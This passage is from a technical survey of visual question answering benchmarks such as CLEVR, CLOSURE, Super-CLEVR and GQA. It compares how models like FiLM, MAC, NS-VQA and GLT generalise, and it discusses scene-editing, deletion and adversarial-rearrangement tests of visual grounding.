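| Comparison, with spatial | As above, but ending "the cylinder left of the block" |
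| "And" | What color is the thing that is left of the ball and is the same size as the cube? |
| "Or" | How many things are cubes or balls that are the same size as the cylinder? |
| "Or", with spatial | How many things are cubes behind the ball or blocks that are the same color as the cylinder? |

On the CLEVR questions closest to each test, NS-VQA scores 100% and MAC scores between 91.6% and 99.2%. FiLM scores 75% on the questions closest to the last test and at least 91% on the others. The table gives the models' average accuracy on the new questions, with an estimate of the accuracy expected from guessing.

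| Test | Guessing | FiLM | MAC | NS-VQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial inside "same" | 50 | 93.4 | 99.0 | 98.3 |
| "Same" inside spatial | 50 | 62.0 | 76.8 | 97.3 |
| Comparison | 50 | 66.2 | 65.3 | 96.1 |
| Comparison, with spatial | 50 | 65.8 | 66.2 | 95.4 |
| "And" | about 36 | 41.4 | 63.7 | 33.3 |
| "Or" | 33 | 34.4 | 75.2 | 69.5 |
| "Or", with spatial | 33 | 35.2 | 70.4 | 50.4 |

For the "or" tests, Bahdanau and colleagues allowed only the answers 1, 2 and 3 and made them equally common, so FiLM's 34.4% is about what it would get by always answering "1". On comparisons, FiLM and MAC score only about 15 points above chance.

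Scores on the new questions varied widely between training runs, which the averages do not show. NS-VQA scored essentially 100% on CLEVR in every run, but its scores on the "or" test had a standard deviation of 28 points. MAC's standard deviation was 0.11 points on CLEVR and 13 on the "or" test. Two copies of a model can therefore have the same CLEVR score but very different abilities on new questions. Scores also depended on the implementation. MAC's original code averaged 57.8% on the "or" test, compared with 75.2% for the reimplementation in the table.

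### Misreading the question or misreading the image

NS-VQA's failures on CLOSURE come from the network that translates questions into programs, not from its vision. The images come from CLEVR's validation set, where NS-VQA's object lists were good enough to answer almost every question. Ordinary code runs the programs, so the translation network is the only part that can go wrong with a new phrasing.

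In the invented scene, for example, the answer to "How many things are cubes or spheres that are the same size as the cylinder?" is 3, because there are two cubes and one large sphere. A parser that has only seen spatial phrases after "or" might write `relate(left)` instead of `same_size`. Both spheres are to the left of the cylinder, so the program would count them both and return 4, even though every object and property in the model's scene graph would be correct.

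In a module network, either the program or the modules that run it may be at fault. Bahdanau and colleagues separated the two by giving the modules the correct programs. They did this for IEP's modules, which they call Tensor-NMN, and for a new design of their own, Vector-NMN. (NMN stands for neural module network.)

| Modules and test | Closest CLEVR questions | New questions, correct programs | New questions, parser's programs |
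|---|---|---|---|
| Tensor, "or" | 94.4 | 44.8 | 34.1 |
| Vector, "or" | 92.7 | 91.5 | 64.9 |
| Tensor, "and" | 99.0 | 64.9 | 37.6 |
| Vector, "and" | 98.1 | 86.3 | 32.5 |
| Tensor, "same" inside spatial | 98.3 | 79.3 | 79.8 |
| Vector, "same" inside spatial | 98.5 | 98.7 | 97.3 |

On the "or" test, the vector modules lose about 1 point with correct programs and another 27 when they depend on the parser, so nearly all of that model's loss comes from parsing errors. The tensor modules lose 50 points even with correct programs. Using the parser appears to lower their score by only 11 more, but by then the score is at chance and can hardly fall further.

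On the "and" test, both models score below 40%. The vector model does slightly worse even though its modules are far better, so the two scores alone don't reveal the difference between the modules.

### How the two kinds of module differ

A tensor module outputs a grid of features, with many values for each position in the image. Only the module at the start of a program receives the image, and later modules work from the outputs of earlier ones. Each module also has its own filters. Two modules can therefore learn an encoding that works between them but is meaningless to a module they were never combined with in training. The Unique module in Liu and colleagues' IEP-Ref is a likely example, because only the next module could use its output.

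A vector module sees the image every time and passes on only a single list of numbers. It works much like FiLM:

*g* = R(*U*₁ ∗ (γ₁*x* + β₁)),

output = maxpool(R(*U*₂ ∗ (γ₂*g* + β₂) + *x*)).

Here *x* holds the image features, ∗ applies a set of filters, and R replaces negative values with zero. The name of the step and the outputs of earlier modules determine the γs and βs. All modules share the filters *U*₁ and *U*₂. The last operation, max-pooling, keeps only each feature's highest value across the image.

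Bahdanau and colleagues tested some of these changes separately to find out which ones help. Giving every tensor module access to the image did not close the gap, and neither did adding shared filters without max-pooling. They conclude that the narrow connection is a key cause of the improvement. However, the version without max-pooling was also weaker on ordinary CLEVR, at 94.8%, so the comparison does not fully isolate the effect of max-pooling. Max-pooling also makes the model harder to inspect, because its output has no spatial layout to compare with the relevant objects.

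Tensor modules also don't always fail to generalise. In an earlier study, Bahdanau and other colleagues used simpler questions of the form "Is there an X left of Y?" and held back most pairs of objects from training. Tensor modules arranged in a tree generalised perfectly. CLOSURE does not explain the discrepancy.

### Learning from a few examples

Bahdanau and colleagues then added 36 examples of each kind of question to the training data, 252 in all, and repeated them 300 times so that they would still affect training among CLEVR's many questions. NS-VQA, whose scene parser already recognised everything it needed to, reached 100% on all seven tests when the examples came with programs.

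When NS-VQA was not given the correct programs, it had to try out candidates and keep those that gave correct answers. It still reached more than 99% on six tests, but only 51.2% on the "and" test, because its parser gave the right program such a low probability that it was never tried. MAC, which uses no programs, improved to 93.0% on the "and" test and 91.3% on the "or" test, but only to 80.7% and 83.3% on the two kinds of comparison.

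An earlier experiment by Johnson and colleagues used another method to separate parsing errors from visual errors. They trained IEP on short questions, and it scored 95.9% on short questions but 55.3% on long ones. Its parser tended to produce programs that referred to the right objects but left out steps. They then trained the parser on questions of both lengths, without giving it the correct programs, and kept the visual modules fixed. Accuracy on long questions rose to 77.8%, so at least 22 points of the original loss came from the parser.

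### Models that narrowed the gap

MGN, the model by Saqur and Narasimhan, represents both the question and the image as graphs and matches them before writing a program. Its average over the seven CLOSURE tests is 80.9%, compared with 77.2% for NS-VQA. (The improvement of 4.77% that they report is relative, and amounts to 3.7 percentage points.)

In *Latent Compositional Representations Improve Systematic Generalization in Grounded Question Answering*, Bogin, Subramanian and colleagues (2020) introduced GLT, a model that reaches 99.1% on CLEVR and 96.1% on CLOSURE. It learns to answer questions without any programs, though its object detector was trained on 5,000 annotated scenes. For every stretch of words in the question, GLT calculates the probability that the words refer to each object. It combines shorter phrases into longer ones by keeping one part's objects, taking the intersection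 or union of both, or applying a general visual operation for relations like "left of". It interprets each phrase without access to the rest of the question.

Removing these restrictions hardly affects accuracy on CLEVR.

| Version of GLT | CLEVR | CLOSURE |
|---|---|---|
| Full model | 99.1 | 96.1 |
| Each word can draw on the whole question | 98.9 | 87.5 |
| General visual operation only | 99.0 | 83.8 |

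A 0.1-point difference on CLEVR thus accompanies a 12-point difference on CLOSURE. The result in the middle row is less certain because its CLOSURE scores had a standard deviation of 12 points.

Bogin and colleagues also found that CLOSURE accepts only one reading of some ambiguous questions. In "Is there a cube behind the ball that is the same color as the cylinder?", the last phrase can describe the ball or the cube, but CLOSURE assumes it describes the ball. They therefore scored MAC, FiLM and their own model on both readings and kept each model's better score, which allowed either reading as long as the model used it consistently. With this scoring, MAC averages 72.4% and FiLM 60.1%.

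Yamada and colleagues built modules from Transformer layers, all working on one shared representation of the image. On CLOSURE, their model beats a standard Transformer, which scores 57.4%, by more than 30 points. Some of this difference comes from parsing, because their model receives the correct programs while the standard Transformer has to read the questions. They also trained a Transformer that receives the programs as text, which is the fairer comparison for judging the modules.

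### CLEVR-Humans

People phrase questions less predictably than templates do. For CLEVR-Humans, Johnson and colleagues asked crowdworkers to write questions about CLEVR images that would be hard for a smart robot. The answers had to be words that CLEVR uses, and the researchers discarded questions that at least two of three other workers got wrong. This left 32,164 questions, including 7,145 in the test set.

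| Model | Trained on CLEVR only | After fine-tuning on human questions |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM, no image | 27.5 | 36.5 |
| Attention model, 2017 version | 50.4 | 57.6 |
| IEP | 54.0 | 66.6 |
| NS-VQA | – | 67.0 |
| FiLM | 56.6 | 75.9 |
| GLT | – | 76.2 |
| MAC | – | 81.5 |

FiLM scores 97.7% on CLEVR but answers little more than half of these questions correctly before fine-tuning. When Perez and colleagues fine-tuned only the part that reads the question, accuracy rose by 19 points with no change to the visual part. Some of this gain may come from learning which answers are common, because the LSTM, which receives no images, also improved by 9 points. The rest suggests that FiLM's visual part was already extracting the information needed to answer many of the questions FiLM had got wrong.

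The remaining errors have several possible causes. People don't use "left" as CLEVR's rule defines it, and some questions call for operations that CLEVR never teaches, such as finding the most common shape. Bogin and colleagues sorted 150 of the questions by what they require. GLT correctly answered 71 of the 80 (89%) that involve only CLEVR's concepts. It also correctly answered 10 of 12 questions about whether all objects of some kind share a property, but neither of the two about reflections and shadows. Six questions had wrong answers in the dataset. A low score on CLEVR-Humans is therefore weak evidence of poor grounding unless someone has examined the errors.

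### What the remaining errors look like

Bogin and colleagues examined 25 of GLT's errors on ordinary CLEVR and traced 21 of them (84%) to visual processing. For example, the model mistook a metal object for rubber, drew a bad bounding box, or misjudged which of two objects was further left when the difference was small. The other four were failed comparisons of numbers or properties. Because the sample is small, the true share of visual errors could be anywhere from about 65% to 94%. The sample also includes only errors, which GLT makes on 0.9% of questions, so it doesn't show how the model reached its correct answers.

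On CLOSURE, only 15 of the 25 sampled errors were failures of vision or comparison, like those on CLEVR. In nine others, GLT divided the question into the wrong phrases, sometimes because the question was ambiguous. In the remaining error, it merged two steps into one.

FiLM makes errors on CLEVR both in recognising objects and in comparing them. Perez and colleagues attribute many of its errors to partly hidden objects, and 96.1% of its counting mistakes are off by exactly one. But in one scene FiLM correctly counted one gray object and two cyan ones, then answered that there were equally many of each, which is an error in comparison.

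Whether a person can spot such faults depends on where they occur. Bogin and colleagues showed 20 people a question, an image and the correct answer, and asked them to predict whether GLT would get it right. Some of them also saw which objects the model had assigned to each phrase. On CLOSURE, seeing these assignments raised the share of correct predictions from 58.1% to 82.5%, because people could see when the model had divided the question wrongly. On CLEVR it made almost no difference (61.4% against 62.5%), because most of the errors there occurred in the general visual operation, which people couldn't inspect.

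## Editing the scene and checking the answer

Even when researchers cannot inspect a model's visual steps, they can edit the scene and check whether the answer changes as it should. CLEVR suits this test because running the question's program on the edited scene gives the correct answer. A useful test includes both edits that should change the answer and edits that should not.

### One question and three edits

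In the invented scene from the earlier sections, the answer to "What color is the cube to the right of the metal sphere?" is green, the colour of cube C. A model would also answer green if, as described earlier, it started from the rubber sphere B, looked for a cube in the right half of the image, or took "metal" to mean "large".

| Edit | Correct answer | Starts from B | Uses the right half | Takes "metal" as "large" |
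|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | green | green | green | green |
| Paint cube C purple | purple | purple | purple | purple |
| Swap the left–right positions of B and C | green | no cube | no cube | green |
| Same swap, and make A small and B large | green | no cube | no cube | no cube |

If a model still answers "green" after the cube turns purple, it didn't use the cube's colour to answer. It may have used the colour of the cylinder, which is also green. An answer of "purple" is evidence that the model used the cube's colour, but all three faulty models pass this test.

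If a model stops answering "green" after the swap, it was probably relying on something other than the relation in the question. If it still answers "green", it is unlikely to have either of the first two faults, though it could be guessing, since a model that finds no cube still has to give an answer. The swap can't reveal the third fault, because sphere A is both the only metal sphere and the only large one, so "metal" and "large" pick out the same sphere wherever the objects are placed. Testing whether a model distinguishes the two words requires changing an object's size or material.

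A wrong answer after an edit can also be an ordinary recognition error. It helps to re-render the unedited scene with slightly different lighting and camera positions, and count how often the answer changes even though nothing relevant to the question has changed.

### Rearranging objects to break a correct answer

*Measuring CLEVRness* (Mouselinos, Michalewski and Malinowski, 2022) trained a network, called the Adversarial Player, to find rearrangements of a scene that make CLEVR models fail. The network takes the scene graph and the question as input, then selects one of seven displacements along each ground axis for every object. It learns from the tested model's answers and doesn't need access to the model's internals.

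Two checks reject unsuitable scenes. The first reruns the question's program and rejects the scene if the answer has changed. The second enforces CLEVR's layout rules, including the size of the area and a minimum of 200 visible pixels per object. Without the second check, the player stretched scenes until the objects looked tiny, which meant testing the model on images unlike its training images.

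The player earns 1 point for changing a correct answer and 0.1 for changing a wrong one. It loses 0.1 if the answer stays the same and 0.8 if a check rejects the scene. Mouselinos and colleagues trained players on sets of 10, 100 and 1,000 questions, with 30 runs from different random starting points. They scored each player on the questions it had trained on, so the method is a search for weak spots in those scenes.

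The table includes MDETR, which is a transformer that detects the objects a text mentions. It also includes a transformer that receives the true scene graph instead of an image. The last three columns show accuracy before and after rearrangement on the set where the player lowered accuracy the most.

| Model | CLEVR | Average, sets of 10 | Average, sets of 100 | Average, sets of 1,000 | Worst set of 10 | Worst set of 100 | Worst set of 1,000 |
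|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FiLM | 96.2 | 83.9 | 89.1 | 93.8 | 100 → 48.0 | 98.0 → 75.6 | 96.4 → 90.8 |
| IEP | 96.9 | 84.3 | 90.3 | 94.1 | 100 → 48.0 | 98.0 → 74.4 | 97.1 → 93.9 |
| TbD | 99.1 | 94.0 | 96.6 | 98.0 | 100 → 69.0 | 100 → 91.1 | 99.4 → 95.5 |
| MDETR | 99.7 | 93.7 | 96.1 | 98.5 | 100 → 60.0 | 100 → 86.4 | 99.5 → 94.5 |
| Transformer with scene graph | 96.8 | 89.3 | 94.7 | 95.7 | 100 → 77.0 | 97.0 → 92.6 | 97.2 → 95.1 |

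On sets of ten questions, rearranging the scenes lowered MDETR's accuracy by about 6 points on average and by 40 points on the worst set. The 40-point drop proves that there is at least one set on which rearrangement easily makes MDETR fail. It is not an estimate of MDETR's accuracy on rearranged scenes, and some extreme results are likely with only ten questions per set.

The worst-set figures for ten questions also look slightly inaccurate, because no model can get 48% of ten questions right. The paper's appendix gives 48.10% for FiLM and 59.82% for MDETR, which are exactly 50% and 60% of their ordinary CLEVR accuracies. The figures for the other five models that Mouselinos and colleagues tested follow the same pattern. The player therefore probably made five of FiLM's ten answers wrong and four of MDETR's.

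A single player has to learn rearrangements for all 1,000 scenes in the larger sets, which is harder than learning them for ten, so the small drops there do not show that the models are more robust. The drop also depends on the player's input. When the player received images instead of scene graphs, MDETR's average on sets of ten stayed at 99.7%. Each drop is a minimum, since a better player might cause more wrong answers.

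Random rearrangement barely lowered accuracy. Mouselinos and colleagues allowed up to 5,000 random attempts per question, on sets where the trained player had succeeded. FiLM's accuracy fell only to 95.8%, and MDETR's and TbD's didn't fall. These results are surprising, because FiLM gets about one in 26 ordinary CLEVR questions wrong, and thousands of new layouts should have produced some errors. The paper doesn't explain why they didn't lower accuracy more. Perhaps few of the random scenes passed the checks, or the figure is an average over all attempts. In any case, CLEVR's own test scenes are random arrangements, so ordinary accuracy already measures how well a model handles them.

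### Did vision or reasoning fail?

Mouselinos and colleagues investigated why the models failed. TbD's program and attention maps stayed the same until the last step, when attention spread to irrelevant objects. FiLM's heatmaps also highlighted irrelevant objects, which could reflect a fault in either perception or reasoning. MDETR still classified every object correctly, and the researchers conclude that its failures came from reasoning.

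A separate object detector, run on scenes before and after rearrangement, found the same number of objects with the same attributes in every pair. In a small survey with 20 pairs of images, people recognised 91% of the cases where the answer should stay the same and 95% of those where it should change.

These checks make it unlikely that the scenes were unreadable, but neither the detector comparison nor MDETR's object labels show whether a model judged positions correctly. Misjudged positions are the most obvious remaining explanation, since rearrangement changes only positions. Objects may also hide each other more than before. The paper describes its scenes as free of occlusion, but its rule of 200 visible pixels guarantees only a patch about 14 pixels square.

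The transformer that reads the scene graph is better evidence for faulty reasoning. It receives the true attributes and coordinates, so it can't misperceive the scene, yet it still lost 7.5 points on average on sets of ten. For at least one model with high CLEVR accuracy, then, some answers depend on irrelevant details of the layout. For models that see images, the experiments do not separate perception errors from reasoning errors. A researcher could test for one faulty shortcut by running the half-image version of `relate` on the scenes that made a model fail. If the shortcut gave the model's wrong answers much more often than chance, it would be a likely cause.

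Adding rearranged scenes to a Relation Network's training data made the network only marginally more robust and slightly lowered its ordinary accuracy. In another experiment, Mouselinos and colleagues generated every possible arrangement of a few objects on a 7-by-7 grid, trained models on some of the arrangements and tested them on the rest. With more objects or more complex questions, the models needed to train on a larger share of the arrangements to reach near-perfect accuracy.

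More recent work uses edited scenes mainly for training. *VICO* (Lu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) trains one vision-language model to edit CLEVR scene graphs and another to answer questions about the results, rerunning the program to get the new correct answers. The editor's reward is highest when the other model gets about half of its attempts right, which favors scenes of medium difficulty over those that cause the most errors. Training that started from 2,000 CLEVR scenes raised an 8-billion-parameter model's average score on nine other benchmarks from 63.2% to 68.4%, but none of those benchmarks tests whether the model still answers correctly after a scene is rearranged.

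### Removing the relevant objects

Deletion tests what a model needs in order to give its answer. Taking away the whole image shows only whether the model uses it at all, whereas taking away selected objects shows which parts matter. Reich, Putze and Schultz (2023), in *Measuring Faithful and Plausible Visual Grounding in VQA*, ask each question three times: with all the objects, with only the relevant ones and with only the irrelevant ones. A question counts as well grounded if

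*â*(all) = *â*(relevant) and *â*(all) ≠ *â*(irrelevant),

where *â* is the model's answer. The measure, FPVG, is the share of questions that meet both conditions. The first condition alone would let through a model that ignores the image, because its answer never changes. Earlier measures tracked the two effects separately, as changes in the probability of the original answer averaged over the dataset. Many questions did well on one and badly on the other, which those averages hid.

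A model can be well grounded even when its answer is wrong, for example if it consistently calls a man "boy" and does so because of the man.

Reich and colleagues used photographs from GQA to test models that receive a list of detected objects. OSCAR+ is a transformer pretrained on images and text, VisFIS is a training method that rewards the use of relevant objects, and VLR is a rule-based system that looks up the answer in a scene graph.

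| Model | Accuracy, all objects | Accuracy, relevant only | Accuracy, irrelevant only | Well grounded (FPVG) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAC | 59.2 | 58.1 | 44.3 | 22.6 |
| OSCAR+ | 70.0 | 71.8 | 50.2 | 26.4 |
| MMN | 68.2 | 64.4 | 43.9 | 28.2 |
| Attention model with VisFIS | 60.0 | 63.7 | 43.3 | 32.6 |
| VLR | 57.4 | 61.3 | 36.0 | 36.2 |

OSCAR+ is the most accurate model, but it answers half the questions correctly even when the scene contains no relevant objects. By this measure, about three quarters of MAC's correct answers are badly grounded.

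Those figures probably overstate the problem. A well-grounded model that has lost its evidence has to guess, and on a yes/no question the guess will match its earlier answer about half the time, so even this model could never reach 100%. The annotations can also be incomplete. If a question asks about the colour of a team's shirts and the annotation marks only one player, removing that player leaves the colour visible on the others.

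The detector adds another error. In *Uncovering the Full Potential of Visual Grounding Methods in VQA*, Reich and Schultz (2024) found that all the relevant objects were correctly detected for only about 27% of the test questions in their GQA experiments. No model can ground its answers properly for the rest. When the test was restricted to the 27%, a standard attention model's accuracy rose from 62.1% to 75.2%.

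CLEVR would avoid the last two problems, because a researcher knows which objects are relevant and can render the scene without them. But the researcher would still need to exclude some questions. In the invented scene, the answer to "Are there more cubes than spheres?" is "no", because there are two of each. With only the irrelevant cylinder left, there are none of either, so the answer is still "no" and a perfectly grounded model would fail the second condition. Without A and C, the question about the metal sphere refers to nothing, yet "red", from the one remaining cube, would count as a pass, and "green", from the cylinder, would count as a failure. It is safer to rerun the program after each deletion and keep only the questions with a new, well-defined answer.

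### What a test on unfamiliar data can show

Researchers often take high accuracy on out-of-distribution tests, where the data differ systematically from the training data, as evidence of good grounding. Reich and Schultz (2024), in *On the Role of Visual Grounding in VQA*, examine when this inference is valid. On an ideal test that no shortcut can pass, they argue,

correct answer → correct reasoning and good grounding.

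A model may use the right objects and still reason badly, so better grounding doesn't necessarily raise accuracy. Higher accuracy reliably indicates better grounding only if the test rules out shortcuts.

By their criterion, a good test should produce almost no correct answers with bad grounding. On four existing tests, which mostly change how often each answer occurs, 28 to 40% of all questions got such answers.

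They then built a test that edits the features the model receives for the relevant object. If the question asks which animal is in the picture, for example, the test might replace a cat's features with those of a dog or a bird. Correct but badly grounded answers fell to between 3 and 6%. A standard attention model scored 16.3% on the edited questions, and VLR scored 81.2%. The attention model reached 64.4% when the researchers corrected the relevant objects' features in the training data, which means that much of its failure came from noisy training input rather than its design.

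Part of the fall to 3–6% may come from the choice of questions, because the new test asks only for the names of objects. A model that has lost its evidence is much less likely to guess the same name twice than to guess "yes" twice. Even so, the edit makes the old answer wrong, which a shift in answer frequencies can't do. Painting cube C purple applies the same test to CLEVR, using a real image instead of altered features.

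### Changing how the objects look

Li, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Super-CLEVR*, replaced CLEVR's solids with 21 models of cars, buses, aeroplanes, motorbikes and bicycles. They then varied four things separately:

- visual complexity, by giving parts of a vehicle their own colours or adding textures, with the same layouts and questions
- question redundancy, by adding or removing details that aren't needed to identify an object
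- concept frequency, by making some shapes, colours and materials rare
- concept combinations, by changing which colours go with which vehicles

The researchers trained models on one version and tested them on others. If accuracy is *a* on the training version and *b* on another, the relative loss is (*a* − *b*)/*a*. The table gives the average relative loss as a percentage, using a slightly different formula for concept frequency. P-NSVQA, the researchers' own version of NS-VQA, keeps the probabilities of several interpretations of the scene instead of choosing the most likely one at every step.

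| Model | Visual complexity | Question redundancy | Concept frequency | Concept combinations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FiLM | 4.0 | 21.3 | 28.5 | 9.0 |
| MDETR | 9.8 | 19.1 | 36.3 | 9.5 |
| NS-CL | 15.6 | 0.9 | 37.4 | 15.4 |
| NS-VQA | 17.5 | 1.7 | 20.9 | 11.4 |
| P-NSVQA | 12.9 | 0.8 | 13.7 | 7.0 |

The models differ most clearly in how they handle redundant details in the questions. MDETR, when trained on questions full of extra details, scored 90.4% on test questions of the same kind but 66.3% on test questions with none. It had evidently learned to rely on descriptions that the questions didn't need. NS-CL stayed between 90 and 92% in the same comparison. Models that run a program step by step lose little accuracy because each step works the same way regardless of the other steps.

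The order reverses for visual complexity. NS-VQA trained on plain vehicles scored 95.2% on them and 73.1% on textured ones. FiLM's loss of 4% is weak evidence of robustness, because FiLM answered only about 53% of the default questions correctly and so had much less accuracy to lose, and the formula doesn't correct for guessing.

An overall score can also hide poor performance on rare concepts. NS-CL, trained on data with uneven concept frequencies, scored 91.1% on a test set with the same frequencies but 60.6% on rare concepts alone. CLEVR's even mix of properties prevents this, but it also means that CLEVR accuracy does not measure how well a model handles rare concepts.

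The results for combinations are harder to interpret. The accuracy of NS-VQA trained on freely mixed colours fell from 92.8% to about 78% on the versions with restricted mixtures. It had seen every combination in training, so new combinations can't explain the fall. A difference in rendering may be the reason, since adding textures caused a fall of about the same size.

*EditCLEVR* (Gadehothur Karnam and Sathish, 2026) makes smaller edits, changing one attribute of one object. It tests visual representations instead of answers, using probes to read every object's attributes before and after the edit. Its strict score requires the probe's output to describe the whole new scene correctly and to show no change except the intended one. With the true object outlines and features from the image network SigLIP 2, the strict score was 86% on familiar combinations of colour and shape. It dropped to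 12% on CoGenT's swapped combinations, even though the probe identified the edited attribute's new value correctly 98% of the time. A test that checked only the edited attribute would have missed the errors elsewhere in the scene. However, the probes were also trained on the familiar combinations, so the probes themselves may have confused colour with shape.

### Image edits for vision-language models

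General models in 2026 have expectations learned from photographs, and edited images can expose them. *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models* (2026) uses 197 pairs of images in which an edit changes a familiar count, such as the number of an animal's legs. It reports that a small Qwen model answered 138 of the normal images correctly but only 6 of the edited ones. For 131 of those 138, the model gave the same answer after the edit. CLEVR scenes have no usual number of red cubes, so relying on familiar counts would help a model little there.

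Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *VisualFLIP*, tested 24 models on 687 pairs of images, with the same question for both and an edit that changes the correct answer. Their first measure is the share of pairs with both answers correct. The second, the collapse rate, is

pairs with at least one correct answer and the same answer twice / pairs with at least one correct answer.

Gemini 3.5 Flash got 81.2% of the pairs right and had a collapse rate of 7.3%. GPT-5-mini got 45.3% right, with a collapse rate of 27.6%. Kimi K2.6 had the lowest collapse rate, 2.9%, but got only 41.6% of the pairs right. It nearly always responded to the edit, so its errors came mostly from misreading the scene rather than ignoring it.

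The collapse rate is hard to interpret for yes/no questions. If the correct answer changes from "yes" to "no" and a model gets exactly one of the two right, it must have given the same answer twice. Every such error therefore counts as a collapse, whatever caused it. A version of the metric for CLEVR should report yes/no questions separately.

Zhu and colleagues also made edits of the same size in irrelevant places. Qwen3.6-Plus changed its answer after 96% of the relevant edits and 2% of the irrelevant ones, as expected from a model with good grounding. GPT-5-mini changed its answer after 81% and 40%, so many of its changes were due to instability. The two images also have to go into separate conversations. When the edited image followed the original in the same conversation, Qwen3.6-Plus repeated its first answer in 39.2% of the cases that counted, compared with a collapse rate of 6.8%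 in separate conversations.

The correct answer is often unclear after a photograph is edited. In one example, *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) removes the stroller from a picture of a woman pushing it, then asks what she is pushing. One version of the test offers "none" as an option for questions that can no longer be answered from the image. *Uncovering Faithfulness Gaps in VLMs via Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing* (2026) edits the things that a model cites as evidence for its answer, but accepts an unchanged answer if enough of the remaining image supports it. Both tests require a judgement about which answers are correct after the edit, whereas CLEVR's programs compute the correct answer automatically.

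Changing the question instead of the image takes less work but gives weaker evidence of visual grounding. *GroundBench* (Sattigeri, 2026) kept each picture of an object and asked about a different part of it. GPT-5 gave the action that suited the new part in 86% of cases. But removing the image did not lower GPT-5's accuracy on the benchmark's ordinary questions that named a part, since a word like "button" is often enough to suggest "push".
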